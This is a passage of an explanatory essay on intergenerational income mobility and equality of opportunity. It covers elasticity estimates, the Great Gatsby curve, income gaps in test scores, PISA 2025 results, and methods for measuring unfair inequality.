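Estimates of the American elasticity vary widely, partly because almost no data set covers people's incomes over their whole working lives. Researchers usually average income from a few years in the middle of each generation's career. For Americans born between 1954 and 1977, *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures* (Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) reports elasticities of 0.41 to 0.54 using the usual methods and 0.6 to 0.7, with an average of 0.64, using its own method.

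*Life-cycle bias* is the error that arises when a study measures income at an age when it is a poor guide to lifetime income. Suppose that at thirty a surgeon's son is still in medical training and earns $60,000, while a mechanic's son works as a mechanic and earns $50,000. At forty-five, the surgeon's son earns $300,000 and the mechanic's son earns $65,000. A study that observed them at thirty would find a gap of only 20%. This pattern is common. *A Lifecycle Estimator of Intergenerational Income Mobility* (2025) reports that the incomes of children from affluent families grow faster even than those of other people with similar characteristics.

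Averaging parents' incomes over only a few years also makes the estimated elasticity too low. The elasticity is the covariance of parents' and children's lifetime log incomes divided by the variance of the parents'. Short averages include temporary luck, such as a good bonus or a spell of unemployment, which raises the variance but has little effect on the children's incomes. If lasting differences between parents have a variance of 0.4 and luck adds 0.1, the estimate will be 0.51 when the true elasticity is 0.64.

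Puerta-Cuartas uses people's observed characteristics, such as education and family background, to estimate their missing incomes between the ages of 25 and 55. He assumes that, among people with the same characteristics, those whose income is missing at a given age earn no more or less on average than the others. He also assumes that errors in predicting children's incomes are unrelated to their parents' lifetime income. He tested the second assumption in fifteen overlapping groups of birth years and found no significant violation in fourteen of them. His results also agree with earlier studies that averaged parents' incomes over many years, which makes them more credible.

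The difference between the estimates is large in practice. If one couple earns twice as much as another over a lifetime, an elasticity of 0.43, the average from the most conventional method, implies that the richer couple's children will earn about 35% more. An elasticity of 0.64 implies 56% more. But comparing the new American figure with older estimates for other countries would be a mistake, because the same biases may have lowered those too.

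The trend is even less certain than the level. Winship (2022), in *Economic Mobility in America*, compared two long-running groups of surveys. In one, the elasticity of daughters' earnings with respect to their parents' income rose from 0.25 for women born in the 1950s to 0.43 for women born around 1980. In the other, it began and ended at 0.26.

### The Great Gatsby curve

Countries with more unequal incomes tend to have less relative mobility. The economist Alan Krueger named this pattern the *Great Gatsby curve* in 2012, after the novel about a poor boy who becomes rich. In Finland, Norway and Denmark, sons inherit less than a fifth of their father's economic advantage or disadvantage. PBS's *The Great Gatsby Curve* puts the share at roughly half in Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

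The curve covers only relative mobility. Finland is at the high-mobility end, but *New paper explores declining income mobility around the world*, from the University of Michigan Survey Research Center, reports that only about 55% of thirty-year-olds in Finland earn more than their parents did, compared with 50% in the United States.

If inequality reduces mobility, it is a cause of injustice even for people who do not mind inequality itself, because children are not responsible for their parents' incomes. The curve alone does not establish this. Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan (2022), in *The Great Gatsby Curve*, show that it could arise if the causation ran entirely the other way. In the equation that defines the elasticity, the variance of log incomes in the next generation is

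β² × (variance in this generation) + (variance of other influences)

If β and the other influences stay the same for long enough, the variance of log incomes settles at the variance of the other influences divided by 1 − β². If these influences are equally large in two countries, one with an elasticity of 0.2 and the other with 0.5, the second will end up with about 28% more variance in log incomes, even though inequality has had no effect on mobility in either. Durlauf and his colleagues cite an estimate that this arithmetic accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences in elasticity between countries.

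Inequality reduces mobility only if it makes children's incomes depend more strongly on their parents'. One explanation is that parents cannot borrow against their children's future earnings. Poor parents may therefore be unable to afford education that would easily pay for itself, and a wider income gap between parents produces a wider gap in what they spend on it. Rich and poor families may also live further apart as incomes diverge, so their children have different schools, neighbours and ambitions.

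Krueger used the curve to predict that American mobility would fall. Brookings' *The Great Gatsby Curve* objects that he applied a correlation across countries to one country over time. It quotes Miles Corak, the economist who assembled the estimates, as saying that the relationship is not causal. American inequality has risen for over forty years without a clear fall in relative mobility.

In *The Short and Long Run Dynamics of the Great Gatsby Curve*, Battiston, Maurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Krueger's prediction holds over a longer period. They linked fathers and sons in American censuses from 1880 to 1940, added modern tax data, and compared changes in inequality with changes in mobility in each county. They found no stable relationship over twenty years, but over almost a century, counties where inequality rose more tended to lose mobility relative to other counties. This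 makes the prediction more plausible, but the evidence for the early period is rough because censuses before 1940 did not record income. The researchers estimated it from each man's occupation, age, race and state, so their estimates miss any widening of pay between men who match on all four.

The result also depends on what counts as mobility. A 2025 paper, *The Great Gatsby Curve: Upward Mobility, Persistence and Inequality*, finds more mobility where inequality is initially higher, when mobility is measured by whether poorer people's incomes grow faster than richer people's.

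### Why low mobility can mislead

Talent and the willingness to use it are related to family background, so low mobility alone is not good evidence that a country lacks Rawls's fair equality of opportunity.

In *Would Equal Opportunity Mean More Mobility?* (2005), the sociologists Christopher Jencks and Laura Tach assume that opportunity is equal when employers reward only what affects performance and every child has the same chance to develop innate abilities. Jencks and Tach argue that parents and children would still have similar incomes in such a society, because they share genes and often want similar things from life. For example, a child whose parents cared more about music than money is more likely to become a poorly paid musician.

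Swedish adoption records give a rough idea of how much of the resemblance between fathers' and children's earnings is genetic. The elasticity between their earnings was 0.23 when fathers raised their biological children, and 0.14 when they raised children adopted before their first birthday. Sons who had never lived with their biological fathers still resembled them, with an elasticity of 0.09. Both comparisons suggest that genes explain about two-fifths of the resemblance. Jencks and Tach add perhaps a tenth for values, and so attribute about half of the resemblance to genes and values together, though they call this a guess. They also point out that genes can affect earnings through injustice, for example when employers discriminate by skin colour.

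Their other argument concerns what they call the "denominator problem". The square of the correlation between parents' and children's incomes is the variance that parents' success explains, divided by all the variance there is. The correlation can therefore change because of things that have nothing to do with parents. Some invented figures illustrate this:

| | Variance that parents' success explains | Other variance | Correlation |
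|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80 | 0.45 |
| Everyone spends heavily on lottery tickets | 20 | 180 | 0.32 |
| Employers adopt equal pay for equal work | 15 | 40 | 0.52 |

The lottery lowers the correlation by adding random differences between people, but few would say that it makes opportunity more equal. Equal pay raises the correlation, but it is progress by Jencks and Tach's definition because it removes arbitrary differences between people with the same skills, including some that depended on having a father in the right union.

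Switching to the elasticity does not solve the problem. Jencks and Tach imagine that Sweden halves its elasticity from 0.50 to 0.25 and also eliminates every other source of variation in earnings. The earnings gaps between children would shrink, but each child would have exactly the same rank as their parents.

In *Would Perfect Mobility be Perfect?*, the philosopher Adam Swift (2004) gives several reasons why a just society would not have *perfect mobility*, in which people's origins have no influence on where they end up. Mobility tables record what happened to people, not what they could have done. If many farmers' sons become farmers, it may be because they like farming. To judge whether this is fair, we need to know how they came to choose it. Two of Swift's cases could produce the same mobility table. In one, children who know that they have equal chances want to do what their parents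 do. In the other, poorer children give up on better jobs because the competition is biased against them and they think it is even more biased than it is.

Some of what parents do for their children, such as reading to them, would pass on advantages even in a just society. Other advantages may be unjust, but abolishing them could do too much harm. A complete ban on inheritance, for example, might discourage so much work that the poorest people ended up worse off. Swift compares tolerating inheritance for this reason to paying a kidnapper's ransom, which may be the right thing to do even though the demand is wrong.

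More mobility would not necessarily satisfy egalitarians either. A luck egalitarian may ask why a clever poor child should end up richer than a rich child with little talent, since neither chose their abilities. Mobility figures also do not measure how far apart the positions are. Moving from the bottom to the top matters much less in a country where the top earns twice as much as the bottom than in one where it earns twelve times as much.

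These arguments show that a positive correlation is not in itself evidence of injustice, but a very high one may still be. In a simplified model of an equal-opportunity society, Jencks and Tach calculate the correlation as

(v + 0.5M²) / (1 + M²)

where v is the correlation between parents' and children's values, and M² is how much genes contribute to differences in earnings relative to values. This is a weighted average of v and 0.5, the correlation they assume for genes. With v at 0.2, the result is 0.35 if genes and values matter equally and 0.44 if M is 2. It cannot exceed 0.5 unless v does.

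On these assumptions, an elasticity of 0.43 could occur in a society with equal opportunity, but 0.64 would be hard to explain without some unfair advantage. The comparison is not exact, because rising inequality pushes the elasticity above the correlation, and people tend to marry others like themselves, which can raise the genetic correlation above 0.5. But if the new American estimate is right, an explanation without unfair advantage is less plausible than it seemed when Jencks and Tach wrote.

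Absolute mobility is a worse indicator of unfairness than relative mobility, because growth alone can make it high. As Swift puts it, "The ladder is really an escalator." In Chetty's data, the cohort born in 1940 had the highest absolute mobility. It included black children who attended legally segregated schools and entered a labour market where many employers openly refused to hire them. Most of them still out-earned their parents, because nearly all incomes were rising. In an economy without growth, only about half of children would do better than their parents, even if every child had an equal chance of every position.

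Jencks and Tach recommend measuring the links between family and success that seem unjust, such as the effect of parents' income on whether children go to college or see a doctor when ill. They describe a method that the sociologist Susan Mayer used to separate the effect of money from that of other family traits. If money itself matters, parents' income before an outcome should predict it better than their income afterwards. Mayer concluded that most of the association between parents' income and test scores came from other traits of the parents. But parents' income during the high-school years predicted college attendance much better than their later income did, which suggests that some children did not go because their parents could not pay.

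### Why mobility might still matter

Some economists think relative mobility has no value beyond what growth provides. Alex Tabarrok, whom Persad quotes, compares a society in which everyone keeps their place with one in which people change places but the distribution stays the same. He sees little difference between them, so he concludes that adding such movement to a growing economy would not improve it. Anyone who applies anonymity to each generation separately must judge the two histories of the five families equally good.

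Persad replies that mobility differs from equality but matters because the two are connected. He distinguishes equality of opportunity, equality of outcome and relational equality, and argues that anyone who values one of them has a reason to value mobility.

Mobility between generations can make incomes more equal when they are averaged over both generations. If the five families keep their ranks, their averages run from 11 to 121 and have a Gini coefficient of 0.43. If the top and bottom families swap, the averages run from 21 to 76 and the Gini is 0.24. This is a weak argument for mobility between generations, though, because each average combines the incomes of different people. A's child may become rich, but that does not help A's parents, who lived on 10, unless they cared about the child's success and lived to see it. The argument is stronger for mobility within one person's lifetime,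 where good years can make up for bad ones.

Relational equality gives a better reason. Elizabeth Anderson, in a passage that Persad cites, writes that egalitarians want "constant circulation among the occupants of the top ranks". If the same families stay rich for generations, they may come to see themselves as a separate class and press governments to protect their position. Debra Satz adds that leaders who all come from one social group will generally represent other people badly, because they may know little about those people's interests. Both arguments concern what a closed elite does to everyone else, so they hold even if its members won their positions fairly. For example, even if genes and inherited values fully explained why judges' children become judges, a court made up entirely of judges' children could still misunderstand the people who appear before it.

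The share of people at the top who grew up there is the most useful statistic for judging how open a country's elite is. The intergenerational elasticity is less useful because two countries with the same elasticity can differ greatly in how open their elites are. Even the share is incomplete, because a country's richest people and its most powerful officials may come from different backgrounds.

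Relative mobility also has a downside, since nobody can rise in rank unless someone else falls. In his dissertation, *Moving toward fairness* (2015), Persad argues that when protecting people from falling conflicts with relative mobility and other important aims, those aims should generally take priority. The economist Tyler Cowen objects that people get used to what they have, so those who fall may lose more happiness than those who rise gain. Swift considers the same objection and answers that justice matters more than total happiness. If a child from a poor family has a fair claim to compete for a good job, the disappointment of a richer child who loses it does not justify keeping the competition closed.

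Growth eases this conflict. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued that in a growing economy, most people who lose rank still end up with more than before, though less than they might have had, so they are more willing to accept measures that help others rise. E's child in the second history was an exception, falling from a family income of 100 to 12 while average income rose by a quarter.

Movement between ranks does not make the hierarchy itself acceptable, either. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie imagined a society in which people at the top and bottom regularly change places, so that everyone's life as a whole goes equally well. At any moment, some people still live much worse than others. If the people at the top can also give the others arbitrary orders, Anderson's objection to that power still applies, no matter who holds it.

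## Educational gaps by family income

In almost every country, children from better-off families score higher on tests on average. Researchers use the size of this gap to measure unequal opportunity and to forecast mobility among today's schoolchildren, whose adult incomes are not yet known.

### How researchers measure the gap

In *The Widening Academic Achievement Gap Between the Rich and the Poor*, the sociologist Sean Reardon (2011) compared American children from families at the 90th percentile of income, about $160,000 a year in 2008, with those from families at the 10th percentile, about $17,500. He measured the gap between their average test scores in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely scores are spread around the average. A gap of one standard deviation equals roughly three to six years of learning in middle or high school.

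Another method measures the slope of test scores against family background. PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds, places each student on an index that combines parents' education, parents' occupations and possessions at home. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that, on average across OECD countries, students one unit higher on this index scored 36 points higher in science. The index accounted for 12% of the variation in scores within countries. The slope measures how much average scores differ between children from different backgrounds, while the percentage measures how well background predicts one child's score. A country can have a steep slope and a low percentage if children from similar families score very differently from one another.

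The economists Martha Bailey and Susan Dynarski compared college completion by family income among Americans born in the early 1960s and those born around 1980. The share who finished college rose from 5% to 9% among children from the poorest quarter of families, and from 36% to 54% among children from the richest quarter. The gap between the two shares grew from 31 to 45 percentage points, but the ratio of the richer group's share to the poorer group's fell from about seven to six.

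### An early warning

To avoid life-cycle bias, researchers have to wait until children are in their thirties or forties to measure their mobility. Students who took PISA in 2025, for example, will not turn forty until about 2050. In *A Country Divided*, Finighan and Putnam therefore compare standard mobility statistics to a rear-view mirror, because they show conditions 30 to 40 years out of date. They prefer to track childhood experiences that predict adult success. They found, for example, that roughly two-thirds of young American children whose parents had no education beyond high school lived with a single parent, up from 20% in the 1960s, while the share had changed little among children of college graduates. They concluded that a mobility crisis was coming.

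Reardon (2021) makes a similar case for test scores in *The Economic Achievement Gap in the US, 1960-2020*. Colleges and employers value the skills that tests measure, so a wider gap in scores now may mean less mobility several decades later.

The accuracy of this forecast depends on how much of a rich family's advantage works through test scores. If the gap between Reardon's two groups is 1.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation raises adult income by 20%, the richer children would earn about 27% more because of their scores. But the two groups' parents differ in income by a factor of nine, and with an intergenerational elasticity of 0.43 the richer children would earn about 2.6 times as much as the poorer ones. On these figures, most of the advantage reaches children in ways that tests do not detect. Mobility could therefore fall without the test score gap widening if, for instance,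 employers began to rely more on family contacts.

### Whether the American gap has widened

Reardon combined twelve surveys that recorded both family income and test scores, and found that the income gap in scores was 40 to 50% larger among children born in 2001 than among those born in 1974. Hanushek, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *The Unwavering SES Achievement Gap*, found almost no change over half a century, though they later revised this to a slow narrowing. Hashim, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Have Income-Based Achievement Gaps Widened or Narrowed?*, found a substantial narrowing.

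| | Tests | Family background | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reardon | Different tests in twelve surveys | Income reported by parents or students | Up 40–50%, births 1974–2001 |
| Hanushek and colleagues | Three series of national and international tests | Parents' education and home possessions | Roughly constant, births 1954–2001 |
| Hashim and colleagues | One national test, the NAEP | Income estimated from census and survey data | Down 0.3–0.4 standard deviations in maths, 1992–2015 |

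The first two results may both be right. Reardon himself found that the gap between children of more and less educated parents had stayed fairly stable. The Hechinger Report's *Inside the Reardon-Hanushek clash over 50 years of achievement gaps* describes a possible explanation, that rich parents now spend more on tutors and other help, so a given amount of income raises test scores more than it once did. An index based largely on parents' education would miss that change.

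Hanushek, Light and colleagues (2022), in *Notes on Trends in the U.S. Income-Achievement Gap*, instead attribute the gap's apparent growth to poor data. In the earliest surveys, students had to guess their parents' income, and in one of them 54% of first-year high-school students declined to guess. Wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. If rich children average 600 and poor children 500, and a tenth of each group lands in the wrong category, the measured averages are 590 and 510. The gap then seems to grow from 80 to 100 when a later survey uses the parents' own reports, even though no child's score has changed. Reardon adjusted for such errors, but his adjustment depended on estimates of how unreliable the answers were.

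This explanation works for the earliest cohorts but not for the period in which Reardon was most confident of his trend. As Hashim and colleagues point out, all his surveys of children born after 1975 asked parents. Hanushek and colleagues' other objections are more damaging for this period. Several of the low estimates for children born around 1980 come from two surveys, one with poorly documented tests and one whose "reading" test asked students to point to a picture that matched a word they heard. When Hanushek and colleagues left out these surveys and four others they considered unreliable, the upward trend disappeared. Two good surveys that used the same tests on people born about twenty years apart both produced a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations.

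Hashim and colleagues used a consistent test that did not record family income, so they estimated incomes from the neighbourhoods around each school and, separately, from students' race, mother's education and place of residence. By their estimates, children at the 10th percentile of income gained one standard deviation in fourth-grade maths between 1992 and 2015, and richer children gained less. The neighbourhood method assumes that students at schools with a wider range of incomes are not also more varied in other ways, which is hard to check.

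In later work with Ximena Portilla, Reardon found that the gap in school readiness at kindergarten entry shrank by 10 to 16% between 1998 and 2010, according to AERA's *In Reversal, Kindergarten Readiness Gaps Narrow* (2016). All these researchers agree that the gap is large, but the claim that it has widened steadily since the 1970s now looks doubtful.

### The 2025 PISA results

OECD (2026) reports that 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in PISA in 2025. In the average OECD country, the most advantaged quarter of students scored 85 points higher in science than the least advantaged quarter. Students at the age PISA tests typically gain about 20 points a year, so the gap equals about four years of learning.

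The gap had narrowed by 13 points since 2022, mainly because advantaged students did worse. The small gain among disadvantaged students was not statistically significant.

| Change in science score, 2022–2025 | Disadvantaged students | Advantaged students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | +5 | −8 | −13 |
| Israel | +7 | −30 | −37 |
| Slovak Republic | +31 | +7 | −24 |
| Uzbekistan | +85 | +87 | +2 |

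In Uzbekistan, advantaged and disadvantaged students both gained about four years of learning, while in Israel the gap narrowed mostly because advantaged students did worse than their predecessors. A ranking based only on the change in the gap would still put Israel's progress first and Uzbekistan's last. Parfit's levelling-down objection is as relevant to scores as to incomes, so it is worth checking how each group did before welcoming a narrower gap.

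The OECD's comparison between 2022 and 2025 does not cover the United States. American students averaged 502 in science in 2025, against an OECD average of 482. The United States and Luxembourg had the widest spread of scores, with more than 290 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. This spread compares students ranked by their scores, whereas Reardon's gap compares students ranked by their parents' income. The two can move in opposite directions. The OECD report *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* finds that the spread in science grew by more than 15 points between 2018 and 2025 in the average OECD country, although the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed after 2022.

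### Test scores have no natural unit

A test can rank students, but a gain from 400 to 450 may not represent as much learning as a gain from 600 to 650. Test designers stretch the top of the scale when they give more weight to hard questions, and the bottom when they give more weight to easy ones. Either choice can change whether the gap between income groups appears to grow.

Suppose a typical poor child scores 4 on a test and a typical rich child scores 36, and a generation later the scores are 36 and 81. The gap has grown from 32 points to 45. If another test designer reported the square root of each score, the gap would have shrunk from 4 points to 3.

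| | Poor child | Rich child | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scale, earlier | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| First scale, later | 36 | 81 | 45 |
| Square-root scale, earlier | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Square-root scale, later | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Both scales rank the children in the same order, but the gap widens on the first and narrows on the second. Converting the scores to standard deviations does not solve the problem, because steps that were unequal on the original scale remain unequal.

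Hashim and colleagues describe how the economist Eric Nielsen reanalysed the two surveys that had used the same tests. The gap was stable with Reardon's method but narrowed when Nielsen used only the order of the scores.

One measure that depends only on the order of scores is how often a randomly chosen rich child outscores a randomly chosen poor child. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1.3 between the group averages means that the rich child scores higher about 82% of the time. Stretching the scale of a given set of scores doesn't change this figure, but the figure would also stay the same if every child learned twice as much. Economists have suggested replacing each score with the average adult income of people who once got it, which gives a meaningful unit. But today's scores may not lead to the same incomes as scores from thirty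 years ago, and no one can check this until today's children are adults.

### What a large gap is evidence of

Gaps between young children seem unfair to many people who accept gaps between adults, because young children have not chosen to work less hard than others. But a gap can have several causes, not all of them unjust.

Unequal school funding is among the hardest educational gaps to defend, since governments decide how to pay for schools. Josh Anderson (2025) reports in *How Inequality Works* that Winnetka, a rich suburb of Chicago, spends over $30,000 a year on each student, while working-class Harvey spends about $18,000. Harvey's students probably need more help, so even equal spending might not give them an equal chance.

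Schools are probably not the main cause of the American gap. In ASCD's *The Widening Income Achievement Gap*, Reardon observes that the gap is already large when children start kindergarten and does not grow much afterwards, and that it even narrowed during the kindergarten and first-grade school years. This does not excuse unequal funding, because better-funded schools might narrow the gap further. Hashim and colleagues cite a study of 64 school finance reforms, which found that the reforms reduced differences in both spending and achievement between rich and poor districts.

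Families choose their neighbourhoods, but local zoning rules can keep cheap housing out of districts with good schools. Parents do nothing wrong by talking and reading to their children more than other parents do, or by passing on genes that make schoolwork easier. A luck egalitarian could still object to the educational gaps that result in both cases.

Admissions preferences can create gaps even between children with the same skills. In 2023 the economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that children from the richest 1% of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of a dozen elite colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. Much of the difference came from preferences for the children of alumni and for recruited athletes. Comparing students with equal scores gives much better evidence of unfairness than the overall gap in college attendance,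 because it rules out most innocent explanations.

### Which advantages parents may give

In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift ask which of the things that parents do for their children a just society must allow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A close relationship between parent and child is extremely valuable to both.
2. That relationship requires parents to be free to share time, interests and enthusiasms with their children.
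3. A just society must protect this freedom, even if some children gain an unfair advantage from it.
4. Buying a place at an elite private school is not necessary for a close relationship, so the value of the family gives no reason to protect it.

Bedtime stories are therefore protected in a way that private schooling is not, regardless of which gives the larger advantage. Swift has said that the evidence shows bedtime stories affect life chances more than elite private schools do. If so, a country could abolish private schools and still have a large gap that no parent did anything wrong to create.

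Brighouse and Swift add that parents have a right to read to their children, but not a right to have their children get better jobs as a result. A government can let parents read to their children and offset the effects by giving other children extra help or by reducing the difference in pay between good and bad jobs.

The distinction is harder to apply to cases that fall between these two. Helping with homework is time together, while paying a tutor looks more like private schooling. Some parents choose a private school because it teaches their religion, and for them sharing a faith is part of the relationship with their child. Brighouse and Swift can reply that parents can share a faith at home, but not every religious parent will agree that this is enough. Swift has argued that parents whose local school is dreadful can justifiably choose a private school to get their child a decent education,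 even though a just society would not offer that option.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political theorist James Fishkin argued in *Justice, Equal Opportunity, and the Family* (1983) that three widely accepted principles conflict:

- *Merit*: positions should go to the best qualified people, through fair competition.
- *Equal life chances*: a child's prospects should not depend on family background, race or sex.
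- *Family autonomy*: parents should be free to shape their children's development, provided that the children get what they need to take part in adult society.

Suppose a medical school has 100 places and half of its applicants come from rich families. Because of how their parents raised them, rich applicants have 80 of the 100 best scores. If the school admits the 100 top scorers, it respects merit and leaves families alone, but rich applicants are four times as likely to get in. If it reserves 50 places for each group, their chances are equal, but 30 places go to people with lower scores than those it turns away. To achieve both merit-based admission and equal chances, the government would have to make the two groups equally qualified before they apply, which would mean interfering in how parents raise their children.

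The conflict is a matter of degree. Free preschool makes children's chances more equal without forcing any parent to use it, and smaller differences in income would leave rich parents with less extra money to spend on their children. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin has proposed making fewer careers depend on success in a single competition, so that failing in any one competition matters less.

If Fishkin is right, even a society that does its best will probably have some gap, so a gap above zero is not in itself evidence that a country has neglected its poorer children. Comparing countries is more informative. The gap in science exceeds 100 points in Germany and the Slovak Republic. In Canada, Estonia and Japan, family background accounts for less than 10% of the variation in science scores, and average scores are well above the OECD's. Parents in these three countries have much the same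 freedom to raise their children as German parents do. So the German gap is probably larger than family autonomy requires, although immigration or inequality between families may explain some of the difference.

### Equal or adequate schooling

In 2007 the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Debra Satz each argued that justice requires an adequate education for everyone rather than an equal one. Anderson would give every child with the potential and interest enough schooling to succeed at a four-year college. Satz ties adequacy to equal citizenship, so a very large gap can itself make the schooling at the bottom inadequate. But once everyone has reached the threshold, neither considers it unjust for some parents or districts to pay for more.

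Brighouse and Swift object that education is partly a *positional good*, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. Suppose two equally talented students both have an adequate education, but one gets the only place at a law school because her parents paid for better teaching. The other lost the place because of his parents' income, yet under a theory of adequacy he has no grounds for complaint.

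The levelling-down objection is also weaker for positional goods. Blinding the sighted does not help the blind, but if rich students lose their extra coaching, poorer students have a better chance of winning the places they compete for. Anderson replies that education is not only a means of beating others. Patients benefit when doctors are better trained, for example, so holding back some students can harm people who were not competing. She would rather require that elites come from all parts of society and serve everyone.

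Someone who wants equal schooling will look at the gap in scores, while someone who wants adequate schooling will look at how many students fall below a minimum. PISA's baseline is a rough version of such a minimum, though far below Anderson's. In reading, the average gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students in OECD countries narrowed by 17 points between 2022 and 2025. But the share below the baseline rose by about two percentage points among disadvantaged students, to 42%, and by about five among advantaged students, to 16%, so by the standard of adequacy, reading got worse for both groups. Brighouse and Swift's argument gives some reason to welcome the narrower gap, since disadvantaged students now face weaker competition, but those students also read slightly worse than those tested in 2022.

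## Separating fair from unfair inequality

Gaps in income and test scores can have innocent causes, so since the early 1990s some economists have tried to measure only the unjust part. Following luck egalitarianism, they count a gap as fair only if it comes from people's own choices. For anyone who accepts that theory, the result measures part of injustice itself, not just a symptom of it.

### Circumstances and effort

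Economists in this field use the term *circumstances* for influences on income that a person is not responsible for, such as sex, ethnicity, place of birth and parents' education. They use *effort* for the influences a person is responsible for, including choices as well as hard work.

Many people draw a similar line. *Inherited Inequality, Meritocracy, and the Purpose of Economic Growth* (Ferreira and Brunori, 2025) describes an experiment in which over 200 students typed text for money. Each student chose a short or long session and was randomly assigned a rate of about 8 or 16 cents per correct word. The students then saw what a partner had done and earned, and could propose a different split of the pair's earnings. A majority compensated people for drawing the low rate, but far fewer did so for working a short session or typing badly.

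John Roemer, an American economist, turned the distinction into a method in 1993. Researchers first sort people into *types*, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances. Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their type, because circumstances also affect how many hours people work. Suppose professors' children typically study 15 hours a week and labourers' children 5. A labourer's child who studies 10 hours studies less than most professors' children but much more than most labourers' children. In practice, researchers rank people by income. Two people who each earn more than 90% of their own type count as having tried equally hard, and any difference between their incomes counts as unfair.

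The assumption is strong because it attributes every difference within a type to effort, including differences caused by illness, luck or circumstances the survey did not record.

### Comparing prospects or comparing equal effort

The *ex ante* version of the method compares the prospects of different types before anyone has acted. Researchers usually measure a type's prospects by its average income, so opportunities are equal when every type has the same average. The *ex post* version compares people who have made equal effort. Opportunities are then equal only when people at the same rank in different types have the same income, so every type must have the same income distribution.

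Suppose that in Early the households with 10, 20 and 30 belong to children of less educated parents, and those with 40 and 100 to children of more educated parents. The averages of the two types are 20 and 70. A convenient index for comparing them is the *mean log deviation*, the average across households of ln(mean income ÷ household's income). It is zero when all incomes are equal, and it splits exactly into inequality between types and inequality within them. For Early as a whole it is

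(ln 4 + ln 2 + ln 1.33 + ln 1 + ln 0.4) / 5 = 0.29

To find the part between types, we replace each income with its type's average:

(3/5) × ln(40/20) + (2/5) × ln(40/70) = 0.19

Under the ex ante standard, 66% of the inequality in Early is unfair. The ex post standard compares the types rank by rank, from 10 against 40 at the bottom to 30 against 100 at the top. This puts unfair inequality at 0.20, or 69% of the total.

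These percentages also depend on the inequality index. The Gini coefficient of the type averages is 0.30, which is 75% of Early's Gini of 0.40. A share of the Gini in one country therefore cannot be compared with a share of the mean log deviation in another.

The two versions can disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Here is an invented society with four people:

| | Low effort | High effort | Average |
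|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Type B | 15 | 65 | 40 |

Suppose the government takes 4 from the low-effort member of type B and gives it to the low-effort member of type A. The averages move from 30 and 40 to 32 and 38, so opportunities become fairer under the ex ante version. But the gap between the two low-effort people grows from 10 to 18, and the person who loses was already the poorest of the four, so the transfer makes things worse under the ex post version. A society in which every type had the same distribution would be fair under both versions, so they conflict only in how they rank societies that fall short of that.

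Similar patterns occur in the British survey that Ferreira and Brunori analysed. One type consists of people from black, Asian and some other ethnic minorities whose parents had medium or high education. Their average income in 2009 was 3% above the national average, so the ex ante version detects no disadvantage. Yet the poorest members of this type had among the lowest incomes for their rank, while those around its 80th percentile had higher incomes than people at the same rank in all but one other type. The ex post version captures both differences, but it relies more on the assumption that equal rank means equal effort.

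### Missing circumstances and small samples

Suppose a survey also records that the household with 100 grew up in the capital and the household with 40 did not. Early now has three types, with averages of 20, 40 and 100, and the share of inequality between types rises from 66% to 80%. Recording another circumstance can raise this share but never lower it. No survey records everything that people cannot control, so the share that researchers would find with perfect data on a few circumstances is a lower bound on the true share. The rest of the inequality is therefore not necessarily fair.

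Estimates can also be too high. If the survey recorded enough details to put each of the five households in its own type, the share would reach 100%, even if some households were richer only because they had worked more. Larger surveys have the same problem when their types are small, because the average of a few people depends heavily on chance. Ferreira and Brunori's data cover sex, country of birth, ethnicity, and both parents' education and occupation. These allow 400,000 types, but the survey had fewer than 11,000 suitable people in any year.

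Hufe (2021), in *Essays on Equality of Opportunity*, reports that some standard methods overstate unequal opportunity in Scandinavian countries by close to 300% and understate it in Germany by more than 40%. Errors this large can easily lead to a wrong ranking of countries.

Recent studies use an algorithm to choose the types. It splits the sample by the circumstance most closely related to income, splits each group again in the same way, and stops when the remaining differences are not statistically significant. In the British data for 2009, the first split was between people whose mothers had at most primary education and everyone else. The worst-off of the nine final types were immigrants from Bangladesh, Canada, Pakistan, Poland and Turkey whose mothers had at most primary education. Their average income was £1,225 a month, 58% of the national average. Canada's inclusion is surprising,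 and a single tree of splits can change a lot with a slightly different sample, so Ferreira and Brunori average the results of many trees. They estimate that unfair inequality was 7 to 9 points of the Gini between 2009 and 2019, slightly less than a third of the total, with little change over the decade.

### Adding freedom from poverty

Equality of opportunity gives no reason to help people who are poor through their own choices. Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl (2018), in *Measuring Unfair Inequality*, illustrate this with a thought experiment from earlier work by Ravi Kanbur and Adam Wagstaff. You are handing out soup to destitute people, and someone tells you that the next person in line had a good start in life and is there only for lack of effort. If you would still hand over the soup, you must accept some principle besides equality of opportunity.

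The principle that Hufe and his colleagues add is freedom from poverty. They construct a fair distribution that satisfies both principles, then measure how far actual incomes are from it. The 2018 version of their index has three steps:

1. Raise everyone below the poverty line exactly to the line, and pay for this with a proportional tax on the part of other people's incomes above it.
2. Scale the remaining income above the line up or down within each type until all types have the same average.
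3. Average the quantity ln(fair ÷ actual) + actual ÷ fair − 1 across households.

The index reduces to the mean log deviation between types if the poverty line is removed. Including the line lets the index detect unfairness when only one of the two principles is violated. Some earlier proposals could not do this, because they treated one principle as a weight on the other. For example, they might measure no unfairness in a society where half of every type was poor.

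Hufe and his colleagues set the line at 60% of median income, which is 18 in Early:

| Actual income | After ending poverty | Fair income, both principles | Fair income, equal opportunity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 27.4 | 40.0 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 74.6 | 60.0 |
| 40 | 38.5 | 27.3 | 22.9 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 52.7 | 57.1 |

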